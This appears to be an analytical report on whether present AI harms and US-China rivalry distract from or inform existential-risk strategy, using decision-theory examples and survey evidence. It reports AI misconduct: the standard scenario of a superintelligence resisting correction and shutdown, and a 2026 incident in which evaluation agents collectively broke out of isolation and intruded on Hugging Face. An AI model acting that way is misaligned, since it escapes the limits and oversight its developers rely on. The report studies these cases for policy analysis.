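# Do near-term AI harms and US-China competition distract from existential-risk strategy or inform it?

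## The question and the terms it depends on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have become, for instance through an irreversible loss of human control over the future. The researchers, campaigners, funders and officials who work to reduce this risk have limited time and money, and must decide how much to give to two related subjects: the harm that AI systems already do, and the rivalry between the United States and China over who builds the most capable systems. Some people in the field think no plan for reducing existential risk can work unless it takes both subjects into account. Others think both take attention away from existential risk, where a failure could not be undone.

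The question is whether someone who aims to reduce existential risk should attend to present harms and US-China competition, and if so, for what purpose. Such a person can care about wrongful arrests for their own sake and still doubt that work on them makes extinction any less likely. Other reasons bear directly on that aim. A failure of today's systems may be evidence of how more capable ones will fail. A present harm may weaken the institutions that would have to respond in a crisis. A campaign about deepfakes may win votes for rules that also cover catastrophes. A plan to slow AI development may be worthless if Washington or Beijing will never accept it. These claims are separate, and someone can believe the last without believing any of the others.

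### Definitions

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both critics and proponents switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. The difference between "catastrophic" and "existential" matters here because much of the disagreement is about whether preventing catastrophes also prevents existential catastrophes.

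A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover from it. A pandemic that a small group starts with AI-designed pathogens and that kills fifty million people would be a catastrophe. Humanity would almost certainly recover, so it would not be an existential one. (The worry has some experimental footing: Swoboda and colleagues recount how researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and got it to produce thousands of candidate chemical weapons.)

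An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard wording, and even critics of the idea quote both parts of it, as in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. Swoboda and colleagues note that the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, but they narrow the term to extinction on the grounds that the AI debate is mostly about extinction. This is simpler, but it would settle part of this report's question by definition. A government that used AI to make itself permanently impossible to remove might kill nobody, so the narrow definition would exclude its rise and every present trend that leads towards it.

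Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In the usual example of an existential risk from AI, developers build a superintelligence whose goals differ from the ones they intended. It resists correction because it could not achieve its goals if someone shut it down or altered it. It is also better than the developers at planning and persuasion, so they never regain control.

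Macrostrategy is the study of which large-scale factors and present actions most affect humanity's long-term future, and therefore what to prioritise. A typical problem is whether another year of work would do more good if devoted to technical methods for controlling AI systems or to a treaty that slows their development. This report's question is also a macrostrategy question.

Near-term harms are those that current or imminent AI systems cause, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and harm to vulnerable users. For example, Detroit police arrested a man named Williams after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to footage of a thief, and he spent 30 hours in jail. Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone* describes this as the first known case of its kind, but not the last.

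### Two opposite charges of distraction

Most published writing on "distraction" concerns the reverse question, whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The complaint that it does became a public quarrel in 2023.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) groups critics' replies into five objections: the risks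 are speculative, the warnings divert attention from real harms, the letters are a manoeuvre to avoid regulation, they hold back AI's benefits, and they feed hype.

Some of those replies came from people whose research the pause letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with parts of the letter, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They attributed the harms of AI to what people and companies do with automated systems now, and wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute. Meredith Whittaker,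 the president of Signal, told The Atlantic that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. The remark still circulates, for instance in fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025).

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for work on errors in facial recognition, made the case more carefully. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book, she objected to people minimising existing harms by ranking hypothetical ones above them, because this shifts money and legislators' attention toward the hypothetical ones. She did not oppose preventing lethal AI systems. She pointed out that companies can decline to release their products if they sincerely fear those products could end humanity.

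The best-known statement of the charge is a June 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argues that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The first complaint ties extinction talk to international rivalry. In the editors' view, people who warn about superintelligence help start the race they then have to worry about.

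In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price answered the editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. He proposed commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a species-threatening technology. By that standard, critics would need to be extraordinarily confident before setting the risk aside. Price did not want anyone to neglect present harms, and his rule does not require it. But the rule does bear on how to divide scarce attention, and it can support the reverse charge, that present harms distract from existential risk.

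This report examines the reverse charge, that present harms or geopolitics distract from extinction risk, which far fewer people have made in print. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) set out to describe a symmetrical feud, but he reports that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. In the opposite direction he found an occasional snide remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety, and comparisons such as one by Geoffrey Hinton, who called bias urgent but ranked replacement by a smarter intelligence as the greater threat. This is a rough impression, because Häggström draws on his own reading and conversations and says his sympathies lie mostly with the safety side. Some people who hold the view may also have no need to publish it. A funder who thinks that work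 on algorithmic bias amounts to moving deck chairs on the Titanic (the worry that Bristow and colleagues attribute to the stereotypical alignment researcher) can fund something else without writing an essay about it.

The two charges need separate evidence. Early survey experiments suggest that reading about extinction leaves people just as worried about discrimination, but this doesn't show that a campaigner who spends a year lobbying on discrimination remains just as effective at working to prevent extinction.

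### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Both charges usually arrive in the vocabulary of time. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to this vocabulary before the quarrel of 2023 made it popular. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions from other writers and found that they used different yardsticks, sometimes within a single pair: one author defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. They separated four dimensions:

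- capabilities, or whether the issue comes from current systems or from much more advanced ones;
- impacts, or whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future;
- certainty, or how well people understand the issue, as against having to speculate about it;
- extremity, or whether to consider effects of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

All four are matters of degree. The first two are competing interpretations of "near". Certainty and extremity have little to do with dates, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as motives for choosing one kind of work or the other. When the labels hide these motives, people argue about the wrong thing. Their example is Oren Etzioni, who tried to rebut Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, even though Bostrom's argument never assumed that it was coming soon.

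Two cases test how well the scheme works. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In the second, slower case, which comes from Prunkl and Whittlestone themselves, automated decisions are slightly unfair to the same groups year after year, until the resulting inequality can no longer be undone.

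| | Hugging Face intrusion | Entrenched inequality | Takeover by a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | current | current | far beyond current |
| Impacts | within days | over decades | permanent, starting whenever such a system arrives |
| Certainty | documented | plausible, hard to measure | disputed |
| Extremity | small beside extinction | large, mostly not lethal | total |

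The slow harm fits neither the near-term nor the long-term category, as Prunkl and Whittlestone intended. It comes from present-day systems, but its worst effects are decades away, so a researcher who uses only those two categories will probably overlook it. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the field was neglecting such cases and focused most of their own research on them.

The intrusion is more awkward for their scheme, because it counts as near-term on every row. The writer Cal Newport agrees with that placement in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, where he treats the attack as the kind of near-future trouble worth fearing, cyber mayhem more than catastrophe. But someone who cares only about the right-hand column still has a reason to study the attack, because the agents acted together outside the limits their developer had set. None of the scheme's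 four dimensions records what an event is evidence of. The scheme also groups together, under "impacts", when a harm begins and whether it ever ends. An existential-risk researcher needs to keep these apart, because only the second is fundamental for someone worried about permanent losses.

### Why dates separate the issues less than they did

When Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote, near-term and long-term AI issues did roughly differ in when they were expected to arise. Häggström recalls that as late as 2021, people usually expected transformative AI to be decades away. The most thorough analysis of 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, gave a median of about thirty years. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping "long-term" as misleading. Bristow and colleagues make a similar objection to "near-term", since bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future.

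Developers now give even earlier dates. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system builds its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*. Both companies sell AI and have an interest in sounding close to the goal. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a much later median date for AGI, 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The dates differ partly because the survey's AGI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a good deal more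 than automating AI research. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

If AI developers are right about short timelines, extinction risk belongs to the same few years as the next round of deepfake legislation, and a politician may have to deal with both in one term. Short timelines lend some support to both sides of the question. They make a harm that needs twenty years to erode a democracy look less relevant, since something larger may happen first. But they also leave little time to build new institutions, so today's laws, agencies and rivalries are more likely to still be in place when extinction risk has to be managed.

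### Four positions

People who accept the aim of reducing existential risk fall roughly into four groups. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp, and those named as examples do not fit their groups perfectly.

One view is that existential-risk strategists should work only on extinction risk. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to this view. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), he says that there is no time left to develop adequate technical safeguards and that all that remains is to raise the alarm. This claim about urgency doesn't show that he thinks present harms are unimportant, or that he would refuse an ally who campaigns on them. Almost nobody publicly defends this view in its strict form, which makes it easy to caricature.

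A second group puts competition with China first and holds that safety depends on winning it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must stay ahead, in part because a comfortable lead would leave room to slow down and get safety right. Häggström finds this argument two-faced, as he does the AI companies that endorse warnings about extinction but keep racing.

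The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh holds that present harms can be part of existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she describes how disruptions that are each survivable could accumulate and weaken a society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. The legal scholar Ryan Calo made a similar argument in his 2023 reply to the extinction statement. As Sætra and Danaher recount, he said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating inequality and degrading information. But he concluded that attention should go to privacy, bias and environmental damage because these harms are happening now. Someone who accepts this mechanism still has to decide how likely the collapse is and whether work on any particular harm makes it less likely.

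The last position leaves that dispute open and looks for policies that serve both purposes. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, doctoral researchers who work on AI safety, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, two other researchers cited by Sætra and Danaher, suggest audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as policies that could serve both purposes. Gebru's allies may not want to cooperate. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are not natural allies of those who work on present harms, and Sætra and Danaher think the chance of even a convenient truce with such critics is perhaps slim.

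## When an issue distracts and when it informs

Whether people who work on present harms and people who work on extinction risk can cooperate depends partly on how much each group's work hinders the other's. "Distraction" is a vague word for that hindrance. It may mean that money has moved, that legislators have run out of time, or that a colleague has forgotten why she took up a subject. The most careful attempt to define the charge addresses its better-known version, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

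### The charge against extinction talk

Swoboda and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026, collected versions of that charge from the press and rebuilt them as one argument with explicit premises. They don't attribute the result to any particular critic. It starts from four alleged effects of talk about existential risk:

- hype about AI and investment in AI increase;
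- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders aim their legislation at future AI.

Another premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does now. Together, the premises imply that such talk does distract, so anyone who disagrees has to reject at least one of them.

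Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each claimed effect of extinction talk exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that extinction talk caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, though many academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates as well, usually by playing risks down, so wealth and power seem to explain executives' prominence better than extinction talk does.

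The legislative record seems to go against the critics. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. The evidence on how companies frame the discussion is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite the head of Google, who called biased output from the company's image generator unacceptable, and a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements kept employees from warning regulators. They infer that companies worry about present embarrassments and would rather restrict discussion of all harms than steer it towards distant ones, but a company could easily do both.

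The paper concludes that critics lack empirical support for the charge. If ChatGPT could explain the investment boom, critics haven't established that extinction talk caused it, but such talk may still have contributed. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper also concedes that some trade-offs are possible. A developer worried about bias might prioritise cleaning its training data, which on some accounts of existential risk would do nothing to reduce that risk.

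The four effects also don't explain how one concern would displace another. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes how this could happen. Governments pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose between them. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public concern gathers around a few subjects. A rule written for one risk can also obstruct work on another. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help to contain a rogue system but make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

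Richards and colleagues meant this as an argument against making extinction a global priority. But it also applies in reverse, because laws, funding and attention are limited and a popular focus on deepfakes or China can leave less of them for extinction risk.

### The mirrored argument

To show that near-term harms or US-China competition distract from existential risk, someone would need four premises:

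1. The adjacent issue receives more money, working time or political attention than it used to.
2. It does so because people promote or discuss it, and would not have done so anyway.
3. Some of those resources would otherwise have gone to reducing existential risk.
4. The lost work would have reduced existential risk by more than the new work does.

If all four hold, the adjacent issue makes an existential catastrophe more likely than it would have been.

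The first premise has some support. Policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, after two years of international AI conferences focused on safety, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. On competition, the US Department of Defense's budget request for AI more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

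Neither fact shows a cause. Brookings adds that policymakers tend to dismiss warnings about existential risk as overblown and speculative. If that is why they moved on in Paris, they might have done so even without another subject to turn to.

Newsom signed the deepfake bills and vetoed the catastrophe bill. This is some evidence that talk of extinction doesn't crowd out concern about present harms, but it is also what we would expect if concern about present harms crowded out concern about extinction. His stated reasons for the veto touch on both international competition and present harms. He said the bill could burden California's AI companies in a competitive global market, and that it overlooked the risks from smaller, specialised models. But California is home to much of the industry, which gave him reason enough to veto the bill without either concern.

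The third premise is about where resources would have gone otherwise. The Pentagon's extra billion would almost certainly not have funded research on controlling superintelligence, so the increase is weak evidence about whether that research lost anything. Transformer reports that talk of a race appears to be "crowding out meaningful policy", but this refers to AI governance in general, and some of the lost measures may have had little to do with extinction. The same article quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, advocates of safety testing might gain votes by mentioning China.

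Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction has no counterpart to the fourth premise. Critics of extinction talk mostly think the extinction risk is negligible, so they see nothing to weigh against the distraction. Someone who wants to reduce existential risk has to make this comparison, because work on an adjacent issue may also reduce that risk.

### A marginal test

One inequality combines the third and fourth premises. Take one extra unit of work on the adjacent issue, where a unit might be a researcher's year or a million dollars, and let

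- f′ be the reduction in existential risk from one more unit of direct work on that risk;
- g′ be the reduction in existential risk from one more unit of work on the adjacent issue;
- d be the amount of direct work that each extra unit of adjacent work displaces.

The extra unit lowers existential risk by g′, but the work it displaces would have lowered that risk by d × f′. The net reduction is g′ − d × f′, so the adjacent issue distracts if d × f′ is greater than g′.

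Suppose f′ is 10 and g′ is 3, in millionths of a probability. These numbers and the values of d below are invented.

| Direct work displaced (d) | Reduction from adjacent work (g′) | Reduction lost (d × f′) | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| −0.1 | 3 | −1 | +4 |

Crowding out means d is positive, so more for one issue leaves less for the other. Spillover means d is negative, as when a scandal over deepfakes leads a newspaper to hire an AI reporter who then also covers extinction risk. Crowding out alone doesn't amount to distraction. When d is 0.2, direct work shrinks by a fifth of a unit, yet existential risk still falls, because the break-even point with these values of f′ and g′ is 0.3.

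The test uses the effect of the next unit because averages can be misleading. The first ten people who check whether AI systems deceive their testers probably achieve more per person than the next thousand. If crowding in direct work lowered f′ from 10 to 4, an adjacent issue that displaced half a unit would no longer distract, since 3 − 0.5 × 4 = +1.

Also, g′ includes only the effect on existential risk, so a campaign against police use of facial recognition might fail the test and still be worth running for other reasons.

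The value of d depends heavily on who does the work, and so does whether work on algorithmic bias is a distraction. A researcher who spends a day a week on bias that she would otherwise have spent on methods for controlling advanced systems has a d of 1. Her day is a distraction unless g′ is at least as large as f′, which is a hard condition to meet. A civil-rights lawyer who takes up the same subject would not otherwise have done alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), so his d is roughly zero and any reduction in existential risk is a net gain.

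The same question applies to funding. The blogger Scott Alexander raised it in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, a reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had urged people to worry about AI's present effects instead of superintelligence. Alexander pointed out that funding for long-term AI risk came from donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk. If the fund stopped paying for AI work, it would probably spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics rather than on present-day AI harms. Likewise, if a charity for the unemployed stopped funding work on automation, it would probably fund something else for the unemployed rather than work on long-term AI risk.

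Attention is harder to trace. Alexander borrowed a distinction from economics. Some topics are complements, so that concern about one raises concern about the other, as with police brutality and police who fake evidence. Others are neutral, and some may be substitutes. In the notation above, d is negative for complements, zero for neutral topics and positive for substitutes. Alexander found it hard to think of substitutes, and noted that nobody says we should worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war. But this is evidence about what people complain about, and attention can drift between subjects without anyone complaining.

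He did allow an exception for money that a funder has earmarked, such as a disability budget that can pay for either research into cures or support for people who are disabled now. A fund for reducing existential risk is one such budget. When it makes a grant for work on algorithmic bias, the money would otherwise have gone to another of the fund's grants, so d may be close to 1. This may be why the charge of distraction comes up among existential-risk funders even if d is small for society as a whole.

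### When knowledge changes a decision

An adjacent issue can also help in a way that has nothing to do with votes or publicity, by changing what existential-risk strategists decide to do. The value of information measures this. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes it as the benefit of learning how an uncertain matter turns out before choosing. If p(a, s) is the chance of a good outcome from strategy a when the facts are s, then

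value of information = E[maxₐ p(a, s)] − maxₐ E[p(a, s)]

where E is the average over the possible facts, weighted by how likely each one is. The left-hand term is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then picks the best strategy for them. The right-hand term is the best average result for someone who has to pick a single strategy without knowing.

In this invented example, a government can either try to secure a lead over its rival or seek a mutual slowdown. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is racing to build superintelligence. The table gives the chance of a good outcome.

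| Strategy | Rival races | Rival does not race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure a lead | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| Seek a mutual slowdown | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

If the government doesn't know whether its rival is racing, it should seek a slowdown, which gives a 0.80 chance of avoiding the bad outcome. If it could find out first, it would secure a lead against a racing rival (0.80) and seek a slowdown with one that isn't racing (0.90), for an average of 0.85. Finding out raises the chance by 5 percentage points, which is a lot when the bad outcome may be extinction.

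Suppose instead that a slowdown works better than expected even against a racing rival, say because inspectors can catch cheating early, so that its chance of success is 0.82 rather than 0.70. Seeking a slowdown is now the better choice in both cases. The average chance of success is 0.86 whether or not the government knows the rival's intentions, so the knowledge is worth nothing. The rivalry still affects the chance of success, which is 0.82 against a racing rival and 0.90 otherwise, but it no longer affects the choice. *Value-of-Information*, a Stanford lecture slide, gives the general rule that information has no value to someone who will not change her decision.

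Strategists need to study the US-China rivalry only if some plausible finding about it would change what they do. People who say that strategy must take geopolitics into account often argue only that the rivalry will affect the outcome, which is hard to deny but doesn't show that studying it would change any decision. The same test applies to present harms. When AI agents break out of a test environment, the incident informs a safety team that would redesign its monitoring as a result. If the team was going to install the same monitoring anyway, the incident only confirms what it already believed.

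The value also depends on how uncertain the decision-maker was to begin with. In the original table, a government already 95% sure that its rival was racing would gain less than one point from certainty. In reality, doubt about whether China is racing seems reasonable. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) describes a Chinese regulator that warns of AI competing with humanity for control, and officials who want to catch up with the United States first.

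Real research rarely delivers certainty. Suppose an analyst judges whether the rival is racing and is right 80% of the time. If the government follows her advice, its average chance of success is 0.825. Her work adds 2.5 percentage points, half of what certainty would add. An analyst who is right 60% of the time adds nothing in this example, because even after she reports that the rival is racing, a slowdown is as good a choice as a lead, and the government could have chosen a slowdown without her. Much commentary on a secretive rival may be about this accurate, which is better than a coin toss but too weak to change a sensible plan.

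### Informative and essential

The strongest claim for studying competition, that no one can make existential-risk strategy without it, would be an exaggeration in the original example. Suppose a government that does nothing has a 0.60 chance of a good outcome. Seeking a slowdown without knowing anything about its rival raises that chance to 0.80, and full knowledge would raise it to 0.85. Knowing the rival's intentions would inform the government's strategy, but the government can get most of the available benefit without that knowledge.

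Different numbers would make the same fact essential. Suppose each strategy gives 0.90 if it suits the rival's behaviour and 0.30 if it doesn't. A government that knows which kind of rival it faces gets 0.90, while one that has to guess averages 0.60 whichever strategy it picks, no better than doing nothing. A fact is essential, in this sense, when the best strategy someone can choose without knowing it achieves little or nothing. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on which strategies are available. If someone invents a plan that works fairly well against either kind of rival, the fact is no longer essential.

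People who call US-China competition or near-term harms essential to existential-risk strategy need to say which decision would go wrong if these issues were ignored, and how badly. Calling them irrelevant requires showing that the same strategy is best whatever the facts about them turn out to be. Both claims are hard to establish, and most reasonable positions fall between them.

According to the lecture slide, free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off, since she can always ignore it. But studying a subject takes time, so what she expects to learn belongs in g′ and the work she gives up belongs in d × f′. A month spent finding out whether a rival would accept inspections may pass the marginal test easily, even with a d of 1, if the answer determines what she does for the next five years. By the second year on the same question, she has probably learned most of what would change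 her mind.

### Goal replacement

The guarantee that free information does no harm also depends on the decision-maker keeping the same aim, which people don't always do. Goal replacement happens when someone studies a means or an obstacle and ends up adopting a different aim. An analyst might begin by asking whether an American lead would leave time for safety work, and a few years later judge every proposal by how many months it adds to the lead. This can happen even if her budget isn't cut and she works as hard as ever on what she still calls AI safety.

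The marginal test would miss this if it counted only hours and dollars, because no resources have moved (d is zero). In the version of the example where a slowdown is better in both cases, it has an average chance of success of 0.86. Someone who now cares about finishing first will choose to secure a lead instead, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by 8.5 percentage points, to 0.775. More information about the rival won't help her, since she will use it to pursue the lead more effectively.

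Near-term harms can replace the goal in a similar way. A safety team may start to record cases where users get a chatbot to break its rules, because these failures could show how well developers control their systems. If managers then reward the team for reducing complaints, it may come to treat that as its purpose, and complaints can fall while the team learns less and less about control.

Goal replacement is hard to recognise from outside, because someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety and someone who wants it for its own sake will support many of the same policies. But if the leading country would use its lead to build superintelligence even faster, only the first would stop wanting it. This check applies to Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable American lead would leave room to slow down, since on that argument the lead helps safety only if the leader actually slows down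 at some point.

Some people who put winning first have not substituted it for another goal. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Transformer quotes, called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. There is no sign that he started out aiming to prevent extinction, so he disagrees with those who did. Others can favour winning without changing their aims because they believe a victorious rival would impose a permanent dictatorship, and an irreversible tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe. That belief could be wrong, but holding it is at worst an error of fact.

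### One issue, two audiences

Whether an issue distracts or informs depends on who is deciding, so the same issue can inform a researcher and distract a legislature. Suppose a researcher must choose between designing inspection methods for a US-China treaty and designing safeguards that a single company could adopt alone. She spends three months studying whether China would accept inspectors. That time is taken from direct work, but the study settles her choice and may keep her from spending years on a treaty that one side would never sign.

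A congressional committee then hears a briefing on her results. It has time for only one AI bill this session and must choose between one that would require developers to test for catastrophic capabilities and one that would subsidise chip factories. Most members favoured the testing bill before the briefing. They hear that China is unlikely to accept inspectors, conclude that the United States is in a race, and pass the chip bill. Nothing they heard made testing less useful, but the session ends without a testing requirement. If the members also come to think of safety as whatever keeps the United States ahead, they may not return to the testing bill next year either.

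An issue can also help policy while adding little to research. An existential-risk researcher would learn almost nothing useful from another study showing that facial recognition makes more errors on some groups than on others. But a legislature that acts on the study might set up an inspectorate with trained staff and the legal power to demand records from developers, and that inspectorate could later help enforce a law on catastrophic risk.

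## Evidence on whether AI concerns crowd one another out

How much direct work an adjacent issue displaces, which is d in the marginal test, is an empirical question. The best experiments test whether talk of extinction makes ordinary people less concerned about present harms. An existential-risk strategist instead needs to know whether attention to present harms lowers concern about extinction, mostly among people who decide how money and time are spent.

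### Headlines and public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The experiments tested critics' claim that warnings about extinction make people care less about bias, misinformation and job losses.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. The first study ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific,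 a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part in more than one study.

Study 1 asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that AI would cause or be capable of causing a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how much it would matter, so Study 2 asked separately, on scales from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three measures.

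As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. The increase was 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, both on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale in Study 3, it was 0.31, with weaker statistical support. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-values account for the 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and a low value means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

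| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

One of the seven effects suggests distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold after adjustment. The effect didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants. The unadjusted p-value there (0.45) implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's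 *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

Ratings provide only limited evidence about crowding out, because participants don't have to choose between harms and can give every one a nine. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but their article bases its argument on the ratings.

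Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they took the existential items literally, since extinction would include everyone's job loss and much more. Many of them may not have considered the scale of the harm at all, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how a specialist who does consider it would react. Concern also doesn't necessarily lead to action. When Emslie (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the theme that mobilised them least.

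The same design could show whether news about bias and job losses makes people less worried about extinction, which is the question that matters to existential-risk strategists. One group read only about immediate risks, and participants also rated existential risks, so that group's ratings can be compared with the control group's. The article charts all four groups' ratings from Study 3, but its text gives no estimate or statistical test of the difference between these two groups. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data with the Harvard Dataverse, so other researchers could run the test.

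People have tended to assume that the result also holds in reverse, so that near-term concerns don't reduce concern about extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to this in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, where he argues that a new reason to fear a technology seldom makes its other effects less frightening. He also reads the experiments as showing that extinction headlines clearly raise concern about immediate harms, which is true of Study 1 but not reliably of the later two. One of his readers objected that the paper's conclusion covers only how extinction concerns affect near-term ones, and argued that the reverse effect could differ. Halting AI development to prevent extinction, the reader reasoned, would also deal with many present harms, or at least allow more time to address them. But someone who thinks the real problem is racist AI may be content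 with a superintelligence that isn't racist, and may draw funding and talent towards building one. Another reader recalled a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky that "modern small issues" had derailed the effort to stop AGI from killing everyone.

Mowshowitz also quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument and now says he was wrong. Narayanan distinguishes distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the second hasn't happened either. In his view, the ethics and safety camps have repeatedly benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, while mostly refusing to work together.

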